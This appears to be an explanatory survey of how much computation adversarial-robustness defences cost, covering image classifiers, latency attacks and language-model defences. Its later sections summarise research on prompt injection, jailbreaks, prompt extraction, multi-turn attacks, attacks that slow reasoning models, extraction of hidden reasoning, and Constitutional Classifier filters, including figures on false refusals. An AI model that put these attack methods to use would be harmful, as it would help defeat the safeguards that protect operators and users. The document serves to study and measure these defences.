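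The annual competition now includes problems of this kind. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every SoundnessBench problem in that edition had a counterexample, so any verifier that claimed to prove one probably had a bug. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) kept the test and added a residual network.

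Passing the test shows only that a verifier made no false claims about the networks tested. Smoothing leaves less room for programming errors because the operator only has to add noise, count votes and apply a formula. Carlini and colleagues' prediction procedure takes fewer than 15 lines of code, excluding the two networks it calls.

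## Time limits in deployed systems

The amount of computation a defence can use depends on the system it is part of. Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image. This delay is not a problem for a developer who certifies a test set in advance, but a camera recording 30 frames a second produces 450 new images in that time.

### Latency, throughput and energy

Throughput is the number of inputs a system processes per second. Extra processors can raise it without reducing latency, the wait for a single answer. Worst-case latency is the longest possible wait for any input. It is hard to determine for a complicated system, so operators often report the 99th percentile instead, the time within which 99% of answers arrive. Energy use is power multiplied by time, so a processor that draws 30 watts for 10 milliseconds uses 0.3 joules.

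If a model takes 10 ms per input and a defence multiplies this by 40, an overnight job that labels a million images would take 4.6 days on one processor instead of 2.8 hours. Nobody is waiting for any particular image, so the operator can rent 40 processors and finish in the original time. The defence then only makes the job more expensive.

A malware scanner has to meet a throughput target, and someone may be waiting for each file. A person opening one attachment might not mind a 400 ms delay, but a mail server that receives 50 files a second would need 20 processors to run the defended model, compared with half of one processor's time for the original.

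A car must process each frame by a deadline and can't add processors while driving. Battery-powered devices also have a fixed supply of energy. A 50 watt-hour battery holds 180,000 joules, enough for 600,000 predictions at 0.3 joules each but only 15,000 if each takes 40 times as much energy.

A small proportional increase in workload can still add a lot of energy use when the baseline is large. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks that slow models down, describes tests on several low-power networks. The network whose workload grew by the smallest factor, 1.09, had the largest absolute increase in energy use.

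### A deadline of 33 milliseconds

At 30 frames a second, a new image arrives every 33 ms. If the system must finish each frame before the next arrives, a model that takes 10 ms can use a defence that doubles its time to 20 ms, but not one that quadruples it to 40 ms. At the 40× multiple that Croce and colleagues measured for AID-purifier, the same model would take 400 ms, during which a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 12 metres. Twelve processors taking frames in turn could keep up with the camera, but each result would still arrive 400 ms after its frame.

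The classifier rarely has the whole 33 ms to itself. Gu and colleagues give a formula for how much one stage can slow down before the system misses its deadline. If the whole pipeline normally takes time $T$, the deadline is $D$ and the stage accounts for a share $f$ of $T$, the system stays on time as long as the stage's slowdown $A$ satisfies

$$A\le 1+\frac{D/T-1}{f}.$$

They use it for slowdowns that an attacker causes, but the arithmetic is the same when a defence causes them. Suppose the other stages take 15 ms, so that $T$ is 25 ms and the 10 ms classifier's share is 0.4. The limit is then about 1.8, so even the 2× defence is too slow, because it raises the pipeline's total time to 35 ms.

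### Comparing defences at equal cost

Developers of a test-time defence usually compare the defended classifier with the same classifier undefended. But if the defence quadruples the computation, they could instead have used that computation to run a static network four times larger. The useful comparison is between the defended classifier and this larger network, each under the strongest attack available.

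In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network with 79 million parameters that scored 71.59% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Their largest network, the 94-layer RobustBench leader, has more than four times as many parameters and scored 73.71%. Computation per prediction grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters in these networks, so a 4× defence added to the smaller one would need to gain more than 2.1 points to be a better use of computation than the larger network. None of the five defences that Croce and colleagues tested on robust classifiers improved robust accuracy.

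This comparison slightly favours the larger network, which had a bigger training budget. It counts only computation, and a purifier may still have higher latency because it must run its steps in sequence.

### How adversarial training scales

Mądry and colleagues had already found that robust classification needs larger networks. Bartoldson and colleagues measured how much larger by training networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on synthetic CIFAR-10 datasets of different sizes and quality. For data of a given quality, they fitted the loss $L$ with the formula

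$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{M^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $M$ is the number of training images and $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The other letters are constants estimated from the experiments.

With good synthetic data, the best network size grows roughly as the training computation to the power 0.48. For the best size to be four times larger, training therefore needs about 18 times the computation and about 4.5 times as many images. The developer trains the network once, but every prediction then runs a network four times larger.

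Larger networks aren't always more robust. The previous leader had 267 million parameters and scored 70.69%, about a percentage point less than the 79-million-parameter network, which Bartoldson and colleagues trained on more images with the same computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) gives more examples from RobustBench. The first and fifth entries on CIFAR-10 are very large networks, but the much smaller WideResNet-28-10 is ninth and a 70-layer network is 43rd.

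A developer can also reduce the computation per prediction by training a smaller network for longer. According to the scaling law, a network half the best size reaches the same loss if it trains on 2.2 times as many images, which takes about 10% more computation. An adversarial training update takes about nine times the computation of an ordinary one, or roughly 27 forward passes per image. If the larger network trains on $M$ images, the extra 10% is 2.7$M$ passes. The smaller network saves half a pass per prediction, so the developer recovers the extra computation after about 5.4$M$ predictions. If $M$ is 500 million, that is 2.7 billion predictions, which a fleet of 1,000 cars with one 30-frame-per-second camera each would make in about 25 hours.

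Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% as compute budgets grow, and that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 data-centre processors. They also showed people the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. Assuming that people would label the other images correctly, human accuracy averaged 90.46%. For 727 of the images, the attack seemed to have changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. The human accuracy figure is tentative because there were only three participants, all from the research team, but the results suggest that some of the remaining errors come from the benchmark and that no amount of computation would remove them.

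### Patches: more training or more processing

An adversarial patch is a visible sticker that covers part of an image and makes a model misclassify the image. Some defences search each image for a patch and remove or blur it before classification, which takes time. *Vax-a-Net* (Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse, 2020) instead trained the classifier to ignore patches.

Ordinary adversarial training was impractical because existing attacks took several minutes to make one patch. Gittings and colleagues trained a generator network to produce patches in less than a second, then trained the generator and the classifier in turn. This took two to three hours for a classifier already trained on ImageNet. The training didn't change the classifier's architecture, so its inference time stayed the same. They measured the following times on a GTX 1080 Ti graphics processor.

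| Defence | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 s | 0.08 s | 0.16 s |
| Vax-a-Net | 0.10 s | 0.08 s | 0.16 s |
| Local gradient smoothing | 0.32 s | 0.40 s | 0.45 s |
| Watermark removal | 1.35 s | not tested | 1.08 s |

Both preprocessing defences also reduced VGG-19's accuracy on clean images, from 69.2% to below 50%, probably because they removed details the classifier needed.

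Vax-a-Net classified 64.2% of images correctly when patches made using the undefended VGG-19 covered 10% of the image, compared with 23.2% for watermark removal and 12.0% for gradient smoothing. When Gittings and colleagues made the patches using the Vax-a-Net classifier itself, its accuracy fell to 41.0%, and to 14.7% for patches covering a quarter of the image. They didn't tailor patches to the two preprocessing defences, whose steps are usually not differentiable, so the scores for those defences may be too high. Vax-a-Net was faster and more accurate than either in this test, but it is far from a complete defence against large patches.

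### Noise and filters

Preprocessing doesn't have to be slow. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) preprocess images without a second neural network. They add random noise to the image and then smooth it repeatedly with a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, giving more weight to those that are close and have a similar colour. This smooths flat areas without blurring edges.

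On a small CIFAR-10 classifier without adversarial training, the filter and noise worked better together than separately. Under an attack that averaged over the noise, accuracy was 0.2% with no defence, 1.2% with the filter alone, 12.0% with noise alone and 18.9% with both. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, noise alone did about as well as the combination.

Stalder and colleagues also adversarially trained larger networks with the preprocessor in place. The table gives these networks' CIFAR-10 accuracies at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The last column shows accuracy under AutoAttack with EoT, which accounts for the preprocessor's randomness.

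| Network | Plain network, AutoAttack | With preprocessor, AutoAttack | With preprocessor, EoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-4 | 58.28% | 67.24% | 62.36% |
| WideResNet-28-10, long training | 64.40% | 73.08% | 70.9% |
| WideResNet-82-12 | 71.41% | 74.32% | 73.00% |

Under ordinary AutoAttack, the largest network with the preprocessor beats the RobustBench leader's 73.71%. Under EoT, it scores slightly less than the leader but is about half the leader's size.

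Stalder and colleagues report that their networks match others that need six to nine times as much computation at inference, but the saving depends on which networks are compared. WideResNet-28-10 has about 37 million parameters, and with the preprocessor it roughly matches the 267-million-parameter network at about a seventh of the size. Bartoldson and colleagues' 79-million-parameter network is a stronger competitor, as it is only about twice as large as WideResNet-28-10 and scores 0.7 points more. These comparisons leave out the time for the filters, which run 80 times in sequence for the smaller network and 100 times for the largest. The filters need few operations but may still add noticeable latency.

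Part of the apparent gain may be gradient masking. The preprocessor seemed to help a great deal against large perturbations, but most of that advantage disappeared when Stalder and colleagues used an attack tailored to the filter. At the standard budget, the preprocessor still added at least 5.5 points under every attack they tried on the two smaller networks.

### Fewer steps and smaller purifiers

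A developer who wants to keep a diffusion purifier can save time by running fewer denoising steps. If each step takes as long as the 10 ms classifier, purifying and classifying an input takes about a second with 100 steps and 20 ms with one. In the *ADBM* results, DDIM was about as accurate under attack with one step as with 100.

Distillation trains a smaller or faster network, the student, to imitate a slower one, the teacher. For a purifier, the developer could run the teacher's 100 steps on many training images and then train the student to produce the same result in one pass:

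$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_x\,\big\|S_\theta(x)-P_{100}(x)\big\|_2^2.$$

Here $P_{100}$ is the teacher and $S_\theta$ is the student. The developer does the extra work during training, and the student's running time is the same for every input. But a student that copies the teacher well on the training images may differ from it on images an attacker chooses. The student is also easier to attack, because gradients pass through only one step. If the teacher's measured robustness came from gradient masking, the student is unlikely to share it. The developer therefore has to attack the student directly to measure its robustness.

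### Cascades

A cascade runs a cheap test on every input and uses the slow defence only on those that look suspicious. Zimmer and colleagues' selective defence against query attacks works this way. If a share $p$ of inputs triggers a defence that adds $c$ times the original computation, and the test itself takes almost no time, then

$$\text{mean cost}=1+pc,\qquad\text{worst-case cost}=1+c.$$

With $p$ at 5% and $c$ at 40, the mean running time is 3 times that of the model alone, and the worst case is 41 times. A 10 ms model then averages 30 ms per frame, which is within the 33 ms between frames of a 30-frame-per-second camera. But each suspicious frame takes 410 ms, and about 12 more frames arrive in that time. The cascade meets the throughput target but misses the deadline for every suspicious frame and for many of those waiting behind it.

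The average has little margin either. It reaches 33 ms when 5.8% of inputs look suspicious, so an attacker who raises the share from 5% to 6% makes the queue grow without limit. An attacker who gets every input flagged imposes the worst case of 41×, which limits the processor to 2.4 frames a second. The operator could skip the defence whenever the queue is too long, but an attacker could exploit this by flooding the system with suspicious inputs before sending the adversarial example.

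Gu and colleagues describe GateDrain, an attack on a system in which a small model on a device answers the inputs it is confident about and sends the rest to a larger model in the cloud. With perturbations of up to 8/255, the attack reduced the small model's confidence and raised the share of inputs sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%. This roughly doubled demand on the cloud service, which was already near capacity. In simulations with different arrival patterns, the 99th-percentile latency for other users rose by a factor of 2.3 to 12.8. Twelve simple preprocessing methods, including image compression and added noise, failed to stop versions of the attack that used BPDA and EoT.

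The operator can limit how many inputs go to the slower stage. In GateDrain's evaluation, a limit on each user and a shared limit on all unauthenticated users cut 99th-percentile latency from about 1.7 seconds to 85 ms under a flood of requests from many fake accounts. However, the system then rejected 52.1% of legitimate requests from unauthenticated users, compared with 2.8% without the shared limit. Accuracy on ordinary inputs fell from 89.7% to 85.5% because the small model had to answer more of them.

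### Attacks on speed

GateDrain is a latency attack, an attack meant to slow a system down or increase its energy use. The system's answer may stay correct, so a test that measures only accuracy can miss the attack. Gu and colleagues explain that most latency attacks add work to a stage whose running time depends on the input.

In a car's tracking system, for example, a detector proposes objects in each frame, and a tracker compares them with the objects it is already tracking. The number of pairs to compare grows from 400 with 20 tracked objects and 20 detections to a million with 1,000 of each. An attack called SlowTrack adds false objects that the tracker keeps from frame to frame. On average, it slowed the tracking stage by a factor of 454 but the whole camera pipeline by a factor of 28. This is consistent with tracking taking about 6% of the normal running time, by the formula for $A$.

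Gu and colleagues collect measurements from systems running on hardware including two Jetson computers (small boards for robots and vehicles) and the RTX 3090 (a desktop graphics processor). The defences in the table protect against latency attacks and weren't designed to prevent misclassification.

| System and defence | Hardware | Normal | Under attack | Attacked, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
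| Tracking stage, TrackShield | Jetson AGX Orin | 3.27 ms | 139.90 ms | 6.27 ms |
| Object detector, hardware-aware adversarial training | Jetson Orin NX | not given | 13 frames/s | 43 frames/s |
| Object detector, no defence | RTX 3090 | 15.2 ms | 41.4 ms | not tested |

TrackShield limits how many objects enter each comparison and removes tracks that look false. It reduced the share of frames that missed a 50 ms deadline from 100% to 0.7%, while adding about one millisecond per frame. The position of the limit matters because limiting the results that leave one stage reduces the work of the next stage, but the first stage may already have done all of its own work.

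Static defences have an advantage against these attacks because they do the same amount of work on every input. TrackFlood, another attack on tracking, changed the running time of detectors with fixed computation by at most 1%. The trackers that process the detectors' output did slow down, but with perturbations of 8/255, the ByteTrack pipelines slowed by at most 1.47× and never missed a 33 ms deadline. At 32/255, a pipeline with another tracker slowed by up to 13.5× and missed the deadline on every frame.

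Latency attacks may also be less practical than the largest figures suggest. Gu and colleagues describe an independent study of four attacks on object detectors, covering 15 models and seven hardware platforms. The attacks didn't carry over to other versions or sizes of the same detector. By the study's calculations, attackers can't create enough false objects to exceed a limit of 100 to 500 ms when a graphics processor handles the affected step. A diffusion purifier brought the number of detected objects back to normal, but the study didn't test attacks adapted to the purifier. Running the purifier on every frame would add its own delay.

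### Making reasoning models think for longer

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes another round of computation. An attacker who makes the reasoning longer therefore increases both latency and the operator's costs.

ReasoningBomb, one of the attacks in the survey, uses prompts that led to answers averaging 18,759 tokens, six to seven times as long as answers to ordinary prompts. At 50 tokens a second, such an answer would take more than six minutes. OverThink hides unrelated puzzles in public web pages that a model may read while answering someone else's question. It increased reasoning tokens by up to 46 times, and the answers were still correct.

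These prompts are hard to detect. In the ReasoningBomb paper's tests, the attack evaded the detectors at least 98% of the time. A hard token limit works without identifying the attack, but it also cuts off answers to legitimate questions that need long reasoning. The model can also be told to be brief, but it may not follow the instruction.

A strict time limit may also reduce robustness to other attacks. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation at inference made LLaVA with the FARE encoder noticeably more robust to image perturbations of 16/255, though it helped little against stronger attacks. An operator who allows longer reasoning to gain this robustness also lets a latency attacker cause longer delays.

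Safety filters that use reasoning have the same weakness. Gu and colleagues describe an attack in which crafted text trapped a filter in long reasoning and increased latency by up to 148 times. A single poisoned document could also delay other AI agents that shared the filter.

### Measuring accuracy and timing together

Gu and colleagues argue that researchers should measure accuracy and timing together while the system is under attack, because separate tests can miss failures that affect only one of them. The SlowTrack attack slowed the tracker and reduced a standard tracking score from 57.19 to 1.08. The TrackShield defence brought latency back almost to normal but didn't restore tracking accuracy, so a report on timing alone would make the system appear to have recovered.

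One suitable measure for a classifier with a deadline is the share of attacked inputs that it labels correctly and on time. Suppose a test-time defence labels 75 of 100 attacked images correctly but is late on 30. It gives between 45 and 70 correct answers on time, depending on how many of the late answers were wrong. A static network with 71% robust accuracy that always meets the deadline would be better in every case. The attacker should also be free to aim for either a wrong answer or a late one, since both count as failures.

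Gu and colleagues recommend reporting the amount of work, such as the number of operations or tokens, together with measured times and the exact hardware, batch size and software. They also ask for the normal running time, because a slowdown expressed as a multiple depends heavily on it. In an attack on a network split between a device and the cloud, latency rose to about 11 ms on two datasets. This was a 22-fold increase on CIFAR-10, where the normal latency was 0.5 ms, but only 1.5-fold on Tiny ImageNet, where it was 7.4 ms. Both systems would have met a 33 ms deadline if there were no other stages.

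## Longer reasoning and safety filters in language models

An image classifier's robust accuracy is measured against a stated set of perturbations, such as all changes of up to 8/255 per colour value. Researchers have no agreed equivalent for text. A limit on the number of changed words wouldn't separate edits that change a request's meaning from those that don't, because changing one word can reverse the meaning, while rewriting every word can preserve it. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) points out that this undermines adversarial training, because the developer has to know which changes to train against. A safety policy can help someone judge a given prompt, but it doesn't give the developer an efficient way to search through all the prompts an attacker might write.

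Success is also harder to define. An image has a correct label, whereas an attack on a language model succeeds if the model produces harmful output or follows instructions from the wrong person. Most tests cover one of these attacks:

- A harmful request asks for something the model should refuse. A jailbreak is a way of presenting such requests that gets the model to comply.
- Prompt injection hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads while working for someone else.
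- Prompt extraction tries to make the model reveal confidential text, such as a password in the operator's instructions.

A person or another model has to judge the answers, and judges often disagree. In one test by Zaremba and colleagues, an automated grader marked an answer about plagiarism as assistance with illicit behaviour, but the researchers found nothing illegal in it. A model that refuses every request would have an attack success rate of zero, so evaluators also have to count refusals of ordinary requests. These false refusals correspond to lost clean accuracy in an image classifier.

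### Reasoning for longer

Zaremba and colleagues varied how long OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned before answering. They didn't train the models against the attacks or tell them what kind of attack to expect. In one set of tests, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked block of text that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer, so checking whether an attack had worked didn't require interpreting a policy.

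For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the attack success rate tended towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. When the attacker wanted the model to give seven times the right answer, attacks rarely succeeded at first, probably because a model that reasons very briefly can't carry out the attacker's instruction. Their success rate rose with more reasoning before it fell. More reasoning also reduced the success rate to zero in most tests of prompt injection through a web page.

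For harmful requests, the researchers combined 60 prohibited questions with 35 known jailbreaks and averaged the scores of the worst 10% of answers to each question. Like union accuracy, this measure assumes an attacker who knows which jailbreaks work best on each question. By this measure, robustness rose almost steadily with the amount of reasoning.

Longer reasoning didn't help when an attacking program could reword the prohibited questions freely. The program had up to 25 attempts per question and usually needed only a few, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this mainly to the grader. Many reworded questions had no obvious harmful purpose, so the model may have followed its policy by answering, even though the answer also served the original request. This is plausible, but any useful information the attacker got is still a problem for the operator, even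 if the model broke no rule.

Zaremba and colleagues also tried a white-box attack that directly sets the numbers representing the attacker's text inside the model, which users of an ordinary service can't do. Without limits on those numbers, the attack quickly reached a success rate of nearly 100%. With limits, longer reasoning helped in almost all tasks, but a large enough attack still worked well at every amount of reasoning tested. They were also less confident that the limited attack was as strong as it could be.

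Forty people attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They continued until they had 20 successful prompts for each level. The researchers also tested each level with the 80 prompts that had succeeded at the other four.

| Reasoning level | Prompts from other levels that worked | Average attempts per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 36% | 11.0 |
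| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (most) | 19% | 22.6 |

The highest level roughly doubled the number of attempts an attacker needed, but 23 is still small. The top three levels are indistinguishable in the middle column, because chance alone could easily shift these percentages by several points with only 80 prompts.

An attacker can also interfere with the reasoning itself. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less and so become easier to attack, though o1-preview resisted it better. An operator could watch for unusually short reasoning, but very long reasoning was also a warning sign. More reasoning lowered the average success rate of attacks, but at every requested level of reasoning except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in typical cases. An operator therefore can't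 assume that a particular answer is safer because the model took longer over it. The models sometimes got stuck in unproductive loops, so an attack that lengthens reasoning may cause wrong answers as well as wasted computation.

### When the attacker can read the reasoning

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on 12 open-source reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They controlled the amount of reasoning by setting a budget of 100 to 16,000 tokens. If a model reached its budget, they made it answer immediately. If it tried to finish early, they prompted it to continue.

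When only the final answer was judged, the results largely matched those for the o1 models. As the reasoning budget rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of injected instructions to about 75%, and from resisting about 60% of prompt extraction attempts to about 80%. The budget made little difference for harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every budget.

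These gains required 160 times as many reasoning tokens. At 50 tokens a second, the reasoning would take two seconds with the small budget and more than five minutes with the large one. The gains also relied on clear instructions. Wu and colleagues told the models not to follow any other instructions in the data, and they think longer reasoning helped mainly by giving the models more chance to recognise and apply this rule.

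The results reversed when Wu and colleagues searched the reasoning itself for malicious content, as an attacker could if the service displays the reasoning. By this measure, R1-Qwen-14B's robustness to prompt injection fell from about 90% with 100 reasoning tokens to below 20% with 16,000. Its robustness to prompt extraction fell by roughly 60 percentage points. The models' robustness to harmful requests fell by 20 to 40 points.

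Wu and colleagues explain this with a simple probability argument. If every token has at least a probability $p$ of revealing something it shouldn't, whatever came before it, the probability of at least one such token in a chain of length $L$ is at least

$$1-(1-p)^L.$$

With $p$ at one in 10,000, this is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Even if $p$ varies, extending a text can't remove a secret it already contains. Some decline is therefore built into the measure, and the important question is whether the attacker can use what appears in the reasoning.

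Wu and colleagues argue that the risk from unsafe content in the reasoning depends on the attack. In prompt injection, the attacker usually wants to change the final answer, so the fall in robustness there, the largest in their results, may matter least in practice. In prompt extraction, a password is just as useful to the attacker in the reasoning as in the answer. Harmful instructions can also appear in the reasoning before the model decides to refuse.

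Hiding the reasoning solves only part of the problem. Some models can use external tools while they reason, so an injected instruction may cause a harmful action before the model writes an answer. In a simulated test, the robustness of Phi-4-reasoning fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning budget rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. The models had no real tools, so this is only early evidence. Attackers may also extract hidden reasoning. In a public competition that Wu and colleagues describe, participants extracted it at least ten times from each of o1-preview and o1-mini, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

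For final answers, both papers found that longer reasoning helps a model apply a clear rule but does little for requests that are hard to classify. The papers differ in what the attacker can see, so a threat model for a reasoning system has to state whether the attacker can read the reasoning and whether the model can act before it finishes reasoning.

### Reasoning about an image the model has misread

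Longer reasoning helped much less against altered images. Zaremba and colleagues tested o1-v, a version of o1 that accepts images, on pictures altered by up to 16/255 to fool Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* reports that the attack success rate fell from 46% to 39% at the highest level of reasoning shown.

The paper proposes that extra computation at inference helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. A model can't reach the right answer by reasoning if its image encoder has already lost the relevant information. For example, an ordinary LLaVA model described an attacked picture of an American coot, a black water bird, as an abstract image of a person swimming. Given this description, a separate reasoning model chose "seashore" whether it reasoned a little or a lot. An adversarially trained model described a black bird,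 possibly a duck. Given that description, the reasoning model chose the wrong bird with little reasoning and the right one with more.

The main experiment compares three versions of LLaVA under a white-box attack. The ordinary version had no adversarial training. The second used a FARE encoder trained at 2/255. The third, Delta2, was adversarially trained at 8/255, both when its encoder learned to match images with text and when the whole model learned to follow instructions. The attacker used PGD to make the model give a chosen wrong answer about an object's colour, shape or texture. In the prompt, the defender added a sentence correctly describing the object, repeated it up to five times, and told the model to trust the text over the image. The table shows the average number of steps the attack needed across 12 tests, with a dash where it did not succeed within 100 steps.

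| Model | Perturbation bound | No added sentence | Once | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LLaVA | 16/255 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| LLaVA with FARE | 16/255 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 27.2 |
| Delta2 | 16/255 | – | – | – |
| Ordinary LLaVA | 64/255 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| LLaVA with FARE | 64/255 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Delta2 | 64/255 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

At 64/255, five sentences increased the number of steps by about a fifth for ordinary LLaVA, by just over a third for the FARE version and by a factor of 2.5 for Delta2. The FARE version benefited more at 16/255, where the attacked images were closer to its training images. Both results fit the hypothesis.

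However, the experiment provides little evidence about reasoning, because the models didn't reason for longer. Most of Delta2's gain came from adding the sentence once, which also told the model the right answer. Repeating it four more times added 12 steps, but the standard errors were 8 to 10 steps, so this increase may be due to chance. The number of steps is also a weak measure of security, because an attacker with the model's parameters can easily run 63 steps instead of 25.

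A second experiment did use reasoning. The models chose one of 30 labels for each of the 200 images altered to fool Bard, with or without writing a description first. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Model | Clean, direct answer | Clean, with reasoning | Attacked, direct answer | Attacked, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LLaVA | 69.5 | 82.0 | 38.0 | 44.5 |
| LLaVA with FARE | 61.5 | 71.0 | 56.0 | 65.5 |
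| Delta2 | 62.0 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 73.0 |

The two adversarially trained models gained about as much from reasoning on attacked images as on clean ones, while ordinary LLaVA gained only about half as much. The differences among the LLaVA models are small, though, since the gains of 6.5 and 9.5 points on attacked images differ by only six images out of 200. Even for the larger 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, reasoning raised accuracy on attacked images by only half a point in a harder test with 1,000 labels.

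The paper also tested InternVL 3.5, a model trained to reason at length. Thousands of reasoning tokens improved its robustness significantly only after its image encoder was adversarially fine-tuned. But more robust models did not always gain more from reasoning. With almost no reasoning, encoders fine-tuned at 4/255 did better on attacked images than those fine-tuned at larger bounds, but they gained less from additional reasoning. The researchers suggest that training had already achieved most of the possible improvement. Developers may therefore have to choose between getting robustness from training and from computation on every input.

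### Single prompts and whole conversations

The o1 models date from 2024. A 2026 report on 15 closed models by the technology company Cisco, described in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, includes a more recent comparison. Attacks spread over several messages succeeded 88% of the time against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast in its default setting, which has reasoning off. Turning reasoning on cut this by more than 40 percentage points. Cisco's researchers found no such comparison in any public benchmark or model card they reviewed.

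This effect is much larger than the one Wu and colleagues found for harmful requests. They changed only how long their models reasoned, though, whereas switching reasoning on may change a model's behaviour in other ways. The larger effect was also measured in only one model. Still, a safety score for one setting can be misleading for another setting of the same model.

Cisco's main finding compares single-turn attacks, which consist of one prompt, with multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker can respond to a refusal and build up context. The report used about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks. The table shows attack success rates for some of the models.

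| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models | low single digits | 11% to 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | low single digits | nearly 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | about 18% | 73% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | relatively high | about 8% |

The single-turn scores don't predict the multi-turn ones. GPT-5.4 and the Claude models scored similarly on single prompts, but GPT-5.4 did noticeably worse in multi-turn conversations. Nova 2 Lite did relatively poorly on single prompts and had the lowest multi-turn rate of the 15 models. More than half the models had a gap of at least 15 points between the two tests.

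Extra tries could explain part of the increase. If each try has a 2.8% chance of success, at least one of ten independent tries will succeed about 25% of the time, which is close to GPT-5.4's result. Researchers could separate this from the effect of building up context by comparing each conversation with the same number of unconnected prompts.

The result for Nova 2 Lite also shows a limit of multi-turn tests. An attacker who can send several messages can also send just one, so the best multi-turn attack must succeed at least as often as the best single-turn attack on the same requests. A lower multi-turn rate therefore means the two tests used different requests or the multi-turn attacks missed prompts that would have worked.

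### Filters on prompts and answers

An operator can block harmful prompts and answers with a filter separate from the model. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe such a system from Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a list of permitted and prohibited topics, used a language model to generate examples of both, and trained two classifiers on them. One checks the prompt, and the other checks the answer after every token and can stop it partway through, so users can read the answer as it is generated.

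They evaluated two versions, whose results shouldn't be combined. For the first, a prototype, they invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most prohibited questions in a field. The ten test questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and rewards went up to $15,000. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. But the prototype refused far more ordinary requests than later versions.

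Sharma and colleagues tested the second, more practical version with automated attacks related to chemical weapons. With the filters, the model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts kept out of training, compared with 14% without them. The filters increased refusals on ordinary Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation at inference by 23.7%. The 95% figure is weaker evidence of security than the human test, because a fixed set of attacks doesn't adapt to the filters.

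An increase of 0.38 percentage points in the refusal rate can still affect many people. If one request in 100,000 is an attack, then among a million requests the filters would block nine or ten attacks and refuse about 3,800 additional ordinary requests.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set out to reduce both false refusals and computation. They first found two kinds of attack that got past the earlier filters but also made the guarded model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with another. The difference between the two results suggests that attackers might find versions that reduce accuracy less.

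Their solution was an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt. It took about 50% more computation than the earlier pair of filters. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, so only about 10% of traffic reached the larger one. The table compares how the three systems performed in tests by human attackers. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight prohibited questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

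| System | Attackers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries per vulnerability | Computation, exchange classifier = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer filters | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 0.67 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 1 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 0.19 |

Much of the reduction in computation came from newer models and more efficient software. The updated larger classifier alone used a third as much computation as the original exchange classifier.

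The exchange classifier appears about twice as robust as the separate filters, but this estimate is based on only two vulnerabilities. If the two systems were equally robust and vulnerabilities turned up at random, a test of this size would find two or fewer about one time in five. The two-stage system had almost the same vulnerability rate over more queries, which makes a real improvement more likely, although Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and rewards for that test.

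The final system reuses activations that the guarded model has already computed. A linear probe, a very small classifier, reads these activations to check all traffic with almost no extra computation. If it flags an exchange, a second stage combines the probe with a separate classifier. The system used less than a fortieth of the computation of the exchange classifier and flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of human testing, nobody found an attack that made the guarded model answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model.

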